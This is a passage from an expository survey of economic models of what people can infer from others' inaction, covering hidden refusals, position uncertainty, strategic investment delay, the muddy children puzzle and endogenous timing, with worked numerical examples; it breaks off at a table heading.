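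The fact that nobody ever acted is equally strong evidence whether refusals are visible or hidden. In both settings, silence lowers the social belief until the best possible signal would only just justify acting, so the total likelihood ratio of the silence must end at the same value, which is 0.37 in the solved example. This outcome is more common when refusals are visible. Nobody ever acts on a good project 16% of the time and on a bad one 44% of the time, compared with 14% and 39% when refusals are hidden.

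Which setting produces more inaction depends on the hazard ratio. A hazard rate measures the percentage by which the share of people willing to act shrinks when the threshold rises slightly. The hazard ratio is the hazard rate for a good project divided by the one for a bad project, and it can be written as

l(x) × (1 − F0(x)) / (1 − F1(x))

The hazard ratio is the likelihood ratio of the weakest signal on which someone would act, divided by the likelihood ratio that others attach to seeing an act. If it rises with x, universal inaction is less likely when refusals are hidden, whatever the state. If it falls, universal inaction is more likely, and if it is constant, hiding refusals makes no difference. The reason is roughly that seeing no one act can lower the belief only by a fixed amount before it reaches its minimum. When the hazard ratio rises, an act becomes stronger evidence relatively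 slowly as the threshold climbs, so the absence of an act also remains fairly weak evidence. This leaves more chances for somebody to act before the belief reaches its minimum.

More action isn't necessarily better, though. In the solved example, where the hazard ratio rises, hiding refusals increases the chance that someone takes up a good project from 84% to 86%, but it also increases the chance that someone takes up a bad one from 56% to 61%. The expected net gain falls from 0.070 to 0.061; with perfect knowledge it would be 0.25. Herrera and Hörner prove that hiding refusals always lowers the expected net gain if the hazard ratio rises, and always raises it if the ratio falls. Whether a seller who conceals failed viewings harms buyers as a group therefore depends on a property of the signals that buyers would struggle to estimate.

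### When nobody knows their place in line

Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, also hide refusals, but in their model people aren't told their position in the order either. A known number of people, n, choose in a random order. Each has a private signal and learns how many people before her have acted, but not how many have declined. In this model a down cascade can never occur.

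To prove this by contradiction, suppose that everyone who sees no acts declines, whatever her signal. The first person sees no acts, so she declines. The second then sees no acts either, and declines, and so on to the end of the line. Nobody sees an act whether the project is good or bad, so the silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. A person with a good signal should therefore ignore the silence and act, which contradicts the assumption that everyone declines.

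This shows that silence cannot outweigh everyone's good signals, but it may still carry some weight. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, where they also test the theory in the laboratory, work out how much for signals of accuracy 0.7 and even starting odds. If people who see no acts follow their own signals, the silence lasts until the first good signal. In a long line, the average number of people who see no acts is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, if the project is good, and 1/0.3, or about 3.3, if it is bad. Since each person is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, she is 3/7 as likely to find herself among them when the project is good. In a short line the silence sometimes outlasts the people, and the exact likelihood ratio is

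(3/7) × (1 − 0.3ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

| People in line, n | Likelihood ratio of seeing no acts | Probability of a good project, given no acts and a good signal | Acts needed before people with bad signals also act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 4 |
| 19 | 0.43 | 0.5003 | 7 |

Seeing no one act is never quite as bad a sign as one bad signal, however long the line. Three independent refusals gave the house buyer a ratio of 0.08. The ratio here is much milder because someone usually acts early, so a person who sees no acts is probably near the front. In a line of 19, she has a 42% chance of being first and a 75% chance of being among the first three.

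Cavatorta and colleagues prove a stronger result than the original: for someone who sees no acts, following her own signal is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is her best choice whatever rule the others use. Even if the others all acted against their signals, so that seeing no acts was good news, that news would not outweigh a bad signal of her own.

The margin is thin in large groups, however. In a line of 19, a person with a good signal who sees no one act is 50.03% sure of a good project, so she gains almost nothing by acting. If the starting odds were slightly worse, it would no longer be an equilibrium for everyone in her position to act. The theorem would still rule out universal refusal, for the same reason as before, but it would allow a lot of hesitation. People with good signals would act only some of the time, just often enough that seeing no one act cancels a good signal.

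Seeing a few acts can also be bad news, because a good project would probably have attracted more people by the time a typical person gets her turn. In a line of ten, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 for seeing exactly one act and 0.69 for seeing two, and it does not exceed 1 until three.

Cascades of acting do occur. In a line of ten, four acts are enough to persuade a person with a bad signal to act, and everyone after her then acts too. Unlike in the 1992 model, the evidence keeps getting stronger during the cascade. In a line of 19, a person with a bad signal puts the odds that the project is good at 1.54 to 1 if she sees 7 acts and at 161 to 1 if she sees 18. Seeing 18 acts means that she is last and nobody declined, so the first seven people, who were still following their own signals, must all have had good ones.

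Because only acting can cascade, people act on nearly 60% of occasions in lines of 10 and 19 people, although good and bad projects are equally common. *When half the truth is better than the truth* (Guarino, Huck and Harmgart, 2008), an earlier version of the theory, suggests that a central agency, such as a health agency, may do best to withhold information from the public. Such an agency might want to publish how many doctors have adopted a new drug, but not how many considered it and kept to the old one. But the bias towards acting helps only if the drug is good. The policy makes most sense for an agency that already has its own evidence, or for which failing to adopt a good drug is worse than adopting a bad one.

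### What knowing the date changes

A good project can be ignored for ever in one model but not in the other, at least in a long line. The signals differ too, but the difference in what people know about time is enough to produce this contrast. Consider Herrera and Hörner's setting with the two-valued signals of accuracy 0.7, λ = 1 and even starting odds. While people follow their signals, the log odds fall by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per unit of silence. A good signal adds log(7/3), or 0.85, so after about 2.1 units of silence it only just restores even odds, and from then on everyone declines.

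Silence after that date has a likelihood ratio of 1, exactly as in Guarino and colleagues' argument. But silence before it is still informative, because later visitors know that early visitors would have acted on a good signal and that none did. This early silence sustains the down cascade, which can last indefinitely. A good project ends up in a down cascade 23% of the time and a bad one 53%.

In the model of Guarino and colleagues, people who see that no one has acted can't tell whether they are early or late in line. The first person and the last may both see no acts, so they have to follow the same rule. If that rule is to decline, the first person declines too, and silence is never informative. If people knew when they had arrived, early visitors could follow their signals and later ones could give up.

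A house with a listing date is closer to Herrera and Hörner's model. New ideas are often closer to the other model, since someone who thinks of a product seldom knows when it first became feasible or how many people thought of it before her. Herrera and Hörner ask how many entrepreneurs and scientists have dropped an idea because they assumed they were unlikely to be the first to have it. If they didn't know how long others could have acted on the idea, and their evidence was as good as anyone else's, the other model implies that this assumption alone was not a sufficient reason to drop it.

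Most real cases lie in between, because a buyer who knows the listing date may still not know how many people came. In the earlier case, there was a probability of one half that the estate agent never advertised the house. If it was advertised, people who saw the advertisement arrived at the rate above and have now given up. The likelihood ratio of the silence is 3/7 for a buyer who came through the advertisement, but (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.23) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53), or 0.80, for one who found the house by chance. With a good signal, the buyer who found it by chance should put the probability of a good house at 0.65 and buy it, although a visitor who knew about the advertisement would not.

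What you should infer from an act can depend on the date, as it can with silence. In Banerjee's 1993 model of rumours, people know exactly when a rumour started, and rational people follow it only if it reaches them early enough. Antić and Pei contrast this with their own model, in which nobody knows when the process began. They think their assumption suits a technology or rumour that has existed for so long that people can't trace its beginning.

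### Unknown order with visible refusals

Not knowing the order in which others chose can also change what people should infer when they can see refusals. In *The wisdom of the minority*, Callander and Hörner (2009) study people who know how many others chose each option but not in what order, as when consumers see only market shares. If some people are much better informed than others, and the well informed are not too common, it can be best to follow the minority, even a minority of one.

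A simple case like those in the experiments in Brunner and Goeree's *Wise crowds or wise minorities?* shows why. Each person has a 10% chance of knowing which of two options, A or B, is right, and otherwise knows nothing. An uninformed first person tosses a coin. An uninformed second person copies the first, who might have known. The fourth person sees two choices of A and one of B, but not their order. Either the first two chose A and the third chose B, which only an informed person would do, or the first two disagreed. If they disagreed, the second must have been informed, but the third, seeing one vote each, may have tossed a coin and chosen the wrong option. Adding up all the sequences that fit, B is right with probability 0.71. If the fourth person had known the order, she could have copied the first person to disagree with the earlier choices.

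In *Observational learning with position uncertainty* (Monzón and Rapp, 2014), people see a sample of earlier choices, including refusals, without knowing their own position or that of the people they observe. They still learn surprisingly well. In the main example, each person sees only the choice of the one before her. Signals are unbounded and have the same distributions as in Herrera and Hörner's second example. She could do as well on average as the person before her by copying that choice, and she does better by overriding it when her own signal is strong enough. The average improvement equals the square of the probability that the choice she sees is wrong. In a line of T people, the total improvement can't exceed 1, so the average improvement is less than 1/T. The probability that the observed choice is wrong is therefore less than 1/√T, which is under 1% in a line of 10,000.

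Inaction can therefore be informative even when people aren't told their position in line. If refusals are visible, the first person can see that nobody has decided before her, so she follows her own signal. Her refusal is then evidence, even if everyone after her merely imitates it. In the model of Guarino and colleagues, refusals are hidden, so she can't tell that she is first.

When signals are bounded, Monzón and Rapp can guarantee much less. As the line grows, people do at least as well on average as someone acting alone with the most informative signals the bounds allow. If every signal is right 70% of the time, people are guaranteed only 70% accuracy on average, which each could have achieved without looking at anyone else.

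## What if the others are waiting to see what you do?

In the models so far, each person gets one turn and must either act or decline when it comes. But a firm with plans for a new factory can also wait a year to see whether other firms build. If all the firms wait, nobody builds, and each firm sees inaction that its own waiting helped to cause.

Waiting can be worthwhile when an act is hard to undo. A firm that waits to build a factory can still decide either way, but it can't get the money back once it has built. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open option value. Waiting also delays any gain, which models account for with a discount factor, δ. If δ = 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90% of the same gain now. A period here is the time people need to see what others did and respond.

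Rivalry also affects how long people wait. A house buyer who waits may lose the house, and Weeds (1999) notes in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* that the fear of being beaten limits a competitor's ability to delay. But in one equilibrium of her model, two firms with competing research projects both invest later than a single firm would. The models below leave rivalry out, so one person's act affects others only through what they learn from it.

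### Two people with the same problem

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study people who can invest in any period, but only once and irreversibly. Only some people receive an opportunity to invest, and more of them do when times are good. Having an opportunity is therefore a sign that times are good, and it is the only signal anyone has. Nobody can see who else has an opportunity until that person invests. According to Chamley (2020), in *Notes on Information and Coordination*, the American economy of the early 1990s inspired the model, when firms seemed to be waiting for one another to start the recovery.

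Dana and Eric face a state that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each receives an opportunity to act with probability 0.7 if the state is good and 0.3 if it is bad, independently given the state. Acting costs 0.6 and returns 1 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. Dana has an opportunity, so she puts the probability of the good state at 0.7. If she acts now, her expected gain is V = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

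If she waits, she sees whether Eric acts. Let z be the probability that he acts in the first period if he holds an opportunity. If he acts, she has a second good signal, her probability rises to 0.84, and she follows him. If he doesn't act, he may have no opportunity or he may be waiting too, so his silence has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − 0.7z) / (1 − 0.3z)

This is the formula from the example of the three silent people, with z in place of q. The buyer had to estimate q, which was a fact about the market, but Eric chooses z, and his choice depends on what he expects Dana to do.

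Let W be Dana's expected gain from waiting one period and then making her best choice, before discounting. As long as z is above about 0.70, Eric's silence is bad enough news to put her off, so she acts next period only if he acted in this one. Then

W = 0.7 × 0.7z × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.3z × 0.6 = 0.142z

The first term is her gain when the state is good and Eric acts, and the second is her loss when the state is bad and he acts. If z is below 0.70, she would act even if he didn't, so watching him can't change her decision, and W is 0.1.

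Suppose Eric were certain to act if he could. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 0.142 = 0.128 to Dana, which is more than the 0.1 she would gain by acting immediately, so she would wait. But Eric faces the same problem and would wait too, so they can't both be certain to act. They can't both be certain to wait either, because Dana would then learn nothing in the first period, and the delay would reduce her gain from 0.1 to 0.09.

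If both follow the same rule, each must therefore act with the probability that makes acting now and waiting equally good:

V = δW, or 0.1 = 0.9 × 0.142z

This gives z = 0.78. Chamley and Gale prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same rule. The key step is that watching others becomes more valuable as they become more likely to act, because their behaviour then reveals more about who holds an opportunity. It is enough for Dana to think that Eric would act with probability 0.78. Nobody has to decide by tossing a coin.

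### Why one period of silence is enough

If Dana waits and Eric does nothing, her probability of a good state falls from 0.70 to 0.58, which is below the cost of 0.6, so she no longer wants to act. If Eric also had an opportunity and waited, he reasons the same way and gives up too. Nobody acts in the next period either, but this gives them no reason to reconsider, because nobody would have acted then whatever the state.

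When both hold an opportunity, both wait with probability (1 − 0.78)², or about 5%. Their two good signals together would justify a probability of 0.84 and an investment by each of them, but each takes the other's waiting as a sign that the other may have had nothing to invest in.

Seeing Eric do nothing must lower Dana's belief below the cost. If she were still willing to act after that, she would act next period whatever she saw, so she would do better to act straight away. In any equilibrium where people are indifferent between acting and waiting, the worst possible news must therefore be bad enough to stop them from acting. Chamley describes the option value as avoided regret, meaning what a person would pay to undo the investment after bad news. By waiting, Dana gives up a tenth of her gain of 0.1, or 0.01. In return, she has a 55% chance of seeing Eric do nothing and avoiding an investment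 that would then have an expected loss of about 0.02. After discounting, this is also worth 0.01.

The same balance determines how likely people are to act when δ changes.

| Discount factor δ | Chance z that a holder acts at once | Probability of a good state after one silent period | Chance that two holders both wait and then give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.4% |
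| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.598 | 8.3% |

A higher δ can mean that people are more patient or that they can respond to one another more quickly. If they can respond within days, they lose almost nothing by waiting, so in equilibrium they must also learn very little from it. More holders wait, and a mistaken collapse becomes more likely. If a response takes years, everyone who can act does so at once, and nobody is misled by others' inaction. This matches the general results of Chamley and Gale, in which the game ends quickly and investment can collapse when periods are very short, but herding cannot occur when periods are longer.

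A subsidy that starts later can leave Dana and Eric no better off on average. Suppose the government promises to cut the cost of investing from 0.60 to 0.59, but only from the next period, a case Chamley sets as an exercise. Waiting becomes more attractive, so z falls to 0.75, and the chance that two holders both give up rises to about 6%. Their average gain doesn't change, because a holder is still indifferent between waiting and acting now, and acting now is still worth 0.1.

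Worse visibility, on the other hand, need not make a person who waits any less likely to see an act. If each person has a 10% chance of missing the other's act, z rises to 0.87, which exactly offsets the missed acts. This happens because the value of the information gained by waiting must equal the loss from delay, and that loss hasn't changed.

### A crowd can be as quiet as a pair

A thousand people hold far more information than two, so a large group might do better. The next table keeps the same numbers, with δ = 0.9, and changes only the size of the group.

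| People in the group | Chance that a holder acts in the first period | Average number of acts if the state is good | Chance that nobody acts if the state is good | Chance that nobody acts if it is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 20% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 36% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.95 | 39% | 67% |
| Very many | near 0 | 0.94 | 39% | 67% |

In the first row, the 20% includes a 9% chance that neither person had an opportunity. In larger groups that almost never happens, so when nobody acts, there are almost always people who could have. In a population of a million in good times, about 700,000 people have an opportunity, but on average fewer than one of them uses it in the first period. There is a 39% chance that nobody uses it in that period, in which case nobody ever will.

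This is because a large crowd would reveal too much. If even 1% of holders in this population were sure to act at once, everyone else could count how many acted and know the state almost for certain one period later. Every holder would then prefer to wait, including the 1%. So each person's chance of acting has to shrink until the crowd reveals only enough to make up for one period's delay. Chamley and Gale find that adding people simply increases the number who delay.

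The silence of a large crowd can be weak evidence. In the last row of the table, one silent period has a likelihood ratio of 0.58, which makes it weaker evidence than a single bad signal of accuracy 0.7, whose ratio is 0.43. A person who treats a million waiting people as a million refusals badly misjudges the state. She is still right not to act, because the crowd's silence lowers her probability far enough, from 0.70 to 0.58.

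If somebody acts, the process continues. A single act in the first period raises a holder's probability to 0.76, and she must again choose between acting and waiting. For a while, only a handful of people act in each period, and the probability moves up and down. If it falls below 0.6, investment stops for good. If it rises above about 0.94, everyone who still holds an opportunity acts, because acting at once is better than waiting one period, even if waiting would reveal the state for certain. With these numbers, when the state is good, investment still collapses roughly half the time, counting collapses in later periods as well as the first.

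### Where the gain goes

Dana's expected gain in equilibrium is 0.1, the same as if she couldn't see Eric. This equality holds for groups of every size. Since a holder is willing to act in the first period, her expected gain in equilibrium can't exceed V. Chamley and Gale show that the losses from delay cancel everything people could have gained by learning from one another. In the 1992 models, people in a queue got at least part of that gain.

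This fact alone is enough to work out how often a good opportunity goes to waste in a large crowd that can respond almost instantly. In that case, people hardly ever act in a bad state, because waiting a little longer to be sure costs next to nothing. A holder therefore gains 0.4 if the state is good and the crowd surges, and otherwise gets nothing. Her expected gain must still equal 0.1:

0.7 × P(surge | good) × 0.4 = 0.1

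The chance of a surge in a good state is therefore only 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the crowd gives up even though it could have known the truth. People fail to act on good opportunities in this way, but they almost never act on bad ones. *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information* reaches a related conclusion for a different waiting game, finding that outcomes stay random even in large groups whose pooled information would be accurate enough for the best decisions.

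Dana and Eric could ask each other whether they hold an opportunity, but someone who plans to wait would like others to act first, so she has a reason to sound optimistic whatever she knows. Gossner and Melissas (2004), in *Informational Cascades Elicit Private Information*, add costless messages to an investment model of this kind and find that the prospect of learning from others' acts makes the messages less credible. They also find that a cascade can make it worthwhile to tell the truth, because people who expect to learn nothing from the next act have no reason to provoke it.

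An agreed order would help more. Suppose Dana always goes first and Eric always waits. Dana learns nothing by waiting, so she acts at once if she can and expects 0.1, as before. Eric then learns for certain whether she held an opportunity, and his expected gain rises to 0.128. Neither of them wants to deviate. *Robust Information Cascade with Endogenous Ordering* reaches a similar conclusion for large groups of patient people. Nearly everyone waits when they can choose their own timing, and forcing them to move in a fixed order, as in the 1992 models, is more efficient because it reveals more of their information.

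### Acting in bunches

People may not need an outside authority to set the order in which they act. *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (Wang, 2011) studies equilibria in which people with the same evidence behave differently. Everyone can invest and has a private signal. In each period, the members of one group, which Wang calls a bunch, invest if their own signal is good and hold back if it is bad, while everyone else waits regardless of their signal.

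The bunch must be small enough that its own members don't prefer to wait and watch the rest, but large enough that outsiders with good signals find it worth waiting for.

With signals of accuracy 0.7, even starting odds, a cost of 0.6 and δ = 0.9, Wang's conditions give a first bunch of one person. If she declines, a person with a good signal of his own is back at even odds, too low to cover the cost, so everybody gives up. If she acts, others with good signals are at 0.84 and lose more by waiting. They would not wait for just one more signal, because even a bad one would leave them at 0.70, still high enough to act. The next bunch therefore has four people, the number needed to make waiting worthwhile. If at least three of them act, everyone else does too. If two act, another bunch of four forms, and if fewer do, investment stops.

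In a large group that follows this pattern, a good project ends in a surge 62% of the time and a bad one 3% of the time. When everyone used the same rule, a good project had a roughly even chance. Wang proves that when only people with good signals can invest, every equilibrium with bunches is better than the one in which everyone randomises. Members of the first bunch do no worse, and those who come later do strictly better. In a version with two periods, bunches are still too small, or at best the right size, because members don't consider how their acts benefit those who are watching. If people are patient enough, the bunch can shrink to a single person, and the outcome then resembles the fixed queue of 1992.

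Inaction means something different in these equilibria. Wang gives the example of 1,000 people with a first bunch of five. If five people invest in the first period, that is excellent news even though the other 995 have done nothing, because all five signals were good. If the first bunch had been 50 people, the same five investments would mean 45 bad signals. An observer needs to know how many people were supposed to decide, but not who they were.

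That is also the main weakness of the result. Everyone has to know the size of the bunch and whether they belong to it, and people who have never met can't easily agree on this. Wang suggests that small differences between people could help them agree. If some are slightly less patient than others, for example, one arrangement is best for the group as a whole, which gives them a natural way to coordinate. Differences in how well informed people are can also determine who goes first, and the length of a delay is then itself evidence.

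### When everyone could act

In the model of Chamley and Gale, a person without an opportunity to invest can't act, so more acts always mean better news. In Chamley's 2004 model, by contrast, everyone has the option to invest, as in Wang's model, and people differ only in their private signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this removes the bias towards too little investment. It also creates several equilibria that can look very different.

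Little changes if pessimists (people with bad signals) would lose by investing, because only optimists (people with good signals) are then tempted to invest, and they are in Dana's position. The outcome differs when investing is cheap enough that pessimists also expect to gain. Suppose there are very many people with signals of accuracy 0.7, the states are equally likely, investing costs 0.25 and δ = 0.8. Optimists expect to gain 0.45 by investing at once, and pessimists expect to gain 0.05.

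In one equilibrium, everyone invests in the first period. This is the acting cascade of the 1992 model, except that it happens all at once. A person who waited would learn nothing and would only delay her gain.

In another equilibrium, only the optimists act at once. They are 70% of the population in a good state and 30% in a bad one, so anyone who waits can tell the state from how many people act. A pessimist expects 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.18 from waiting, much more than the 0.05 from acting at once. An optimist expects 0.42 from waiting, less than the 0.45 from acting at once, so she doesn't wait. Optimists do equally well in both equilibria and pessimists do better in the second, but nobody can bring it about alone, because a pessimist who waits while everyone else acts at once learns nothing.

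Dana was less inclined to act when Eric was more likely to, because she could learn more by watching him. In a rush, people's decisions instead reinforce one another, because each additional pessimist who acts makes the crowd less informative and gives the remaining pessimists less reason to wait. Chamley gives a numerical example where people see total investment only imperfectly and their signals vary continuously. It has two stable equilibria, one with high early investment and one with low. On average, people's log odds move over 80 times as far in the low-investment equilibrium as in the high-investment one. The level of early investment can therefore suggest whether people are using their private information, with a low level being a sign that they are.

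### Long quiet, then a crash

So far, people have received all their private evidence at the start. In *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994), it keeps arriving. Firms have projects under way and pay to continue them each period. Every firm receives new private signals about whether the projects will pay off, but at first they all continue, so none of this evidence becomes public. Eventually, the firms that have received only bad signals suspend their projects. The number that suspend reveals how common all-bad signals are, and therefore whether the projects will pay off. If they will, these firms resume, and if they won't, every firm stops and the market crashes without any new event to explain it.

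Chamley sets out a mirror image of this model that is easier to calculate, in which business as usual means that nobody invests and the sudden change is a boom. Suppose the initial probability of a good state is 0.36, everyone receives a new signal of accuracy 0.7 each period, investing costs 0.6, and δ = 0.9. There are so many people that the share who act reveals the state exactly.

The people with only good signals are always the first to act. After three good signals, their probability of a good state is 0.88, and acting would give them an expected gain of 0.277. But they know that others with three good signals will act in the fourth period if they get another, and that everyone will know the state in the fifth. Waiting is worth 0.284, so they wait. After a fourth good signal, their probability is 0.94, and they are confident enough to act even though they would learn the state by waiting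 one more period.

If the state is good, 24% of people have had four good signals in a row and act in the fourth period, and all the rest follow in the fifth. If it is bad, only 0.8% act, and nobody follows them. Unlike in the model of Chamley and Gale, the crowd reaches the right answer, but it takes five periods to use information it collectively had in the first.

Inaction in the first three periods is no evidence about the state, even though everyone is watching closely and many are already optimistic. In the fourth period, near-total inaction is conclusive evidence. So someone who sees only that no one has acted yet needs to know whether the most confident people would have acted by now.

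Chamley doubts that such a crash requires the option to delay. A similar crash could probably occur if firms chose each period whether to be active, since they would still accumulate private evidence while their behaviour stayed the same. Delay probably makes the crash sharper, because it gives firms more time to collect evidence before any of them acts, but he considers the question unsettled.

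## What does the length of a delay reveal?

When a group stays silent for several rounds, each round of silence can rule out a different possibility, even though nothing visible has changed. Logicians illustrate this with the muddy children puzzle. Three children all have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that they are muddy. The children must answer at the same moment. Nobody says yes the first two times, but all three say yes the third time.

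If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean foreheads and say yes in round one, so silence in that round rules out a single muddy child. If exactly two were muddy, each of them would see one muddy forehead, infer from the silence in round one that their own was muddy too, and say yes in round two. Silence in round two therefore means all three are muddy. Of the eight possible combinations of clean and muddy foreheads, the father's remark rules out one, and each silent round rules out three more.

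### What the children must know about one another

The children's reasoning could not start without the father's remark that someone is muddy, even though each child can already see two muddy foreheads. Fay thinks she may be clean. If she were, Gus would see mud only on Hana and might think that he was clean too, in which case Hana would see no mud at all. So as far as Fay knows, Gus may think it possible that Hana sees only clean foreheads. The father's remark makes it common knowledge that someone is muddy, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It must also be common knowledge that the children can all see, reason perfectly and answer as soon as they know.

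Doubt about one child is enough to stop the others from being certain. Suppose everyone knows that there is a 10% chance that Hana isn't following the puzzle, in which case she never answers. If Fay were clean, Hana would have worked out in round two that she herself was muddy, unless she wasn't following. Two silent rounds therefore have a probability of 0.1 if Fay is clean and 1 if she is muddy. Starting from even odds, Fay is now 91% sure that she is muddy, but she can't be certain, and Gus is in the same position. Hana can rely on the other two, so if she is following, she alone says yes in round three, and the others can then work out that they are muddy too. If she isn't following, all three stay silent forever.

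Stated opinions can reveal information, as silence can. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis study two people who start with the same beliefs, receive different evidence, and take turns announcing how probable they think an event is. If there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence, the two reach the same probability after finitely many rounds.

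Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and two people, Ines and Jack, want to know whether it is either 3 or 4. Ines learns only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 the number is in, and Jack learns only which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 it is in. The number is 1.

- Ines says 1/3, which rules out 7, 8 and 9.
- Jack says 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6.
- Ines says 1/3 again. If the number had been 4, she would now have been certain, so this rules out 4.
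- Jack changes his answer to 1/3.

Jack changed his mind only because Ines repeated her answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that people can repeat their opinions for any number of rounds before one of them suddenly changes their mind.

People can agree without having pooled their evidence. Suppose Ines and Jack each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and state the probability that the two coins match. Each says 1/2 whichever side came up, so neither learns anything from the other, as in an information cascade. They will both say 1/2 forever, although together they would know the answer. If the coins were slightly biased, each person's answer would depend on which side came up, and the answers would reveal both tosses.

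### Speaking in order of evidence

The children's father divides time into rounds. When people choose when to act, time can pass continuously, and each further moment of silence rules out a few more possibilities. *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions* (Gul and Lundholm, 1995) shows that people's choices can then cluster even though nobody ignores any evidence. *Do Rational Traders Frenzy?* (Smith, 1996) describes an earlier version of the model, in which each person holds a private number and wants to predict the sum of all the numbers accurately and soon. Waiting hurts people more when the numbers are high, so those with the highest numbers go first.

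Two forecasters, Kit and Lea, each have a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and each forecasts the sum of the two numbers. Each loses the square of her forecasting error, plus one sixth of the true sum for every unit of time she takes. In equilibrium, a person with the number x speaks at time 1 − x, unless the other has already spoken.

To see why, suppose Lea's silence so far shows that her number is at most s. If Kit waits until this limit has fallen by a tiny amount ds, her expected squared error falls by (s/4)ds, whatever her own number x is. But she loses (x + s/2)ds/6 by waiting, because she expects the sum to be x + s/2. The gain exceeds the loss as long as s is above x, so she should speak when the limit reaches her own number.

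If Kit has 0.8 and Lea has 0.3, Kit speaks at time 0.2. By then she knows that Lea's number is below 0.8, so she estimates it at 0.4 and predicts 1.2. Lea can work out Kit's number from this forecast and immediately predicts 1.1, which is correct. If Kit had gone first under a fixed order, she would have estimated Lea's number at 0.5 and predicted 1.3. Free timing brings the forecasts closer together because Kit learns from Lea's silence. The table compares averages over all possible numbers.

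| Arrangement | Gap between the forecasts | Squared errors, both people | Cost of delay, both people | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both forecast at once | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| One goes first, with no delay | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Each chooses her moment | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

Lea used both numbers, and Kit used her own number and what she could infer from Lea's silence, though an outsider who saw two similar forecasts in quick succession might suspect that Lea had copied Kit. Their loss from the delay is twice the value of the improvement in Kit's forecast, so they would do better with an agreed order. Making each minute of delay less harmful wouldn't help, because they would wait proportionally longer.

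Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that with more than two people, only the last two act at nearly the same time. When one person acts, the others keep waiting because they can still learn from one another. The researchers therefore think cascade models better explain cases where a whole crowd moves at once.

People with high numbers speak first only because they lose more by waiting. Kit's gain from waiting is the same whatever her number, so if everyone also lost the same amount, a high number would give her no reason to speak sooner. Aghamolla (2016), in *Essay on Analyst Herding*, adds that Gul and Lundholm consider only evenly distributed signals and that their game also has equilibria in which identical people follow different rules.

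Strong evidence can also make people act early even when their costs are equal. Smith studies traders whose signals about an asset are conditionally independent. A trader with strong evidence thinks others are unlikely to reveal enough contrary evidence to change her mind, so she gains less by waiting.

Silence is harder to interpret if some people may have no information. In Aghamolla's model, two financial analysts forecast a firm's value, and either may be uninformed. An informed analyst sometimes keeps quiet so that she seems uninformed and her rival speaks first. Even when information is free, the analysts choose to keep some chance of being uninformed, because the one more likely to be informed tends to have to speak earlier.

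### Moving in order of accuracy

A delay can also show how accurate people's signals are without showing which option they favor. In *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades* (Zhang, 1997), people choose between two investments, and each knows the accuracy of her own signal but not of anyone else's. A better-informed person has less to learn from others, so she is willing to act sooner. Everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then the others immediately copy her.

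Suppose the three most accurate signals have accuracies of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. The most accurate favours investment A, and the other two favour B. Once the best-informed person has chosen A, the second-best-informed person puts the probability that A is right at 0.52, so she follows. Everyone else does too, as in the queue where Ann's signal was slightly more accurate than the others'. Someone who saw all three signals would put the probability that A is right at only 0.23. However large the crowd, it is right only as often as its best-informed member, here 80% of the time.

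In Herrera and Hörner's model of hidden refusals, an act after a long silence is stronger evidence than an early one. In Zhang's model, silence shows that nobody has a very accurate signal, though it doesn't favour either investment, so a rush that starts late is based on weaker evidence than one that starts early.

Zhang concluded that a cascade always occurs in this setting. Cartwright (2015) corrects this result in *Strategic delay and information cascades*. The cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme, although the delay remains in either case. For example, if the next-best-informed person could decline both investments, a probability of 0.52 might be too low to cover the cost of A. But she would invest if her signal agreed with the leader's, so others could tell from her choice which signal she had.

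### When everyone sees how the first attempt turns out

In 1929, the German doctor Werner Forssmann pushed a thin tube along a vein in his arm and into his own heart. The procedure had worked on animals, but many people believed it would kill a human. His survival showed other doctors that a person could live through it, so they no longer had to infer anything from his willingness to try. *Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) uses this story to introduce a model in which the first person to invest reveals the state to everyone, so each person hopes that someone else will take the risk.

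Wagner finds that in every equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs, people delay if and only if no cascade can occur. A cascade is possible when one person is so well informed that her refusal to invest would outweigh even the best signal anyone else could have. She then invests immediately or never, and if she doesn't invest, everyone else gives up at once. When no cascade is possible, people gradually become more pessimistic as they wait.

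Suppose two people have the signals from Herrera and Hörner's solved example, where one person's evidence can put the probability of a good project anywhere from 27% to 73%. The project is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone sees evidence. The possible gain equals the possible loss, so a person on her own would invest if her evidence put the probability above 50%. In the symmetric equilibrium, people with the strongest evidence invest first. The probability needed to invest falls with time, but never below 58%. Someone whose own evidence gives 55% waits for ever, because the other person's continued failure to invest outweighs her mildly favourable evidence.

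| Rule for investing | Lowest private probability at which a person eventually invests | Chance that nobody tries a good project |
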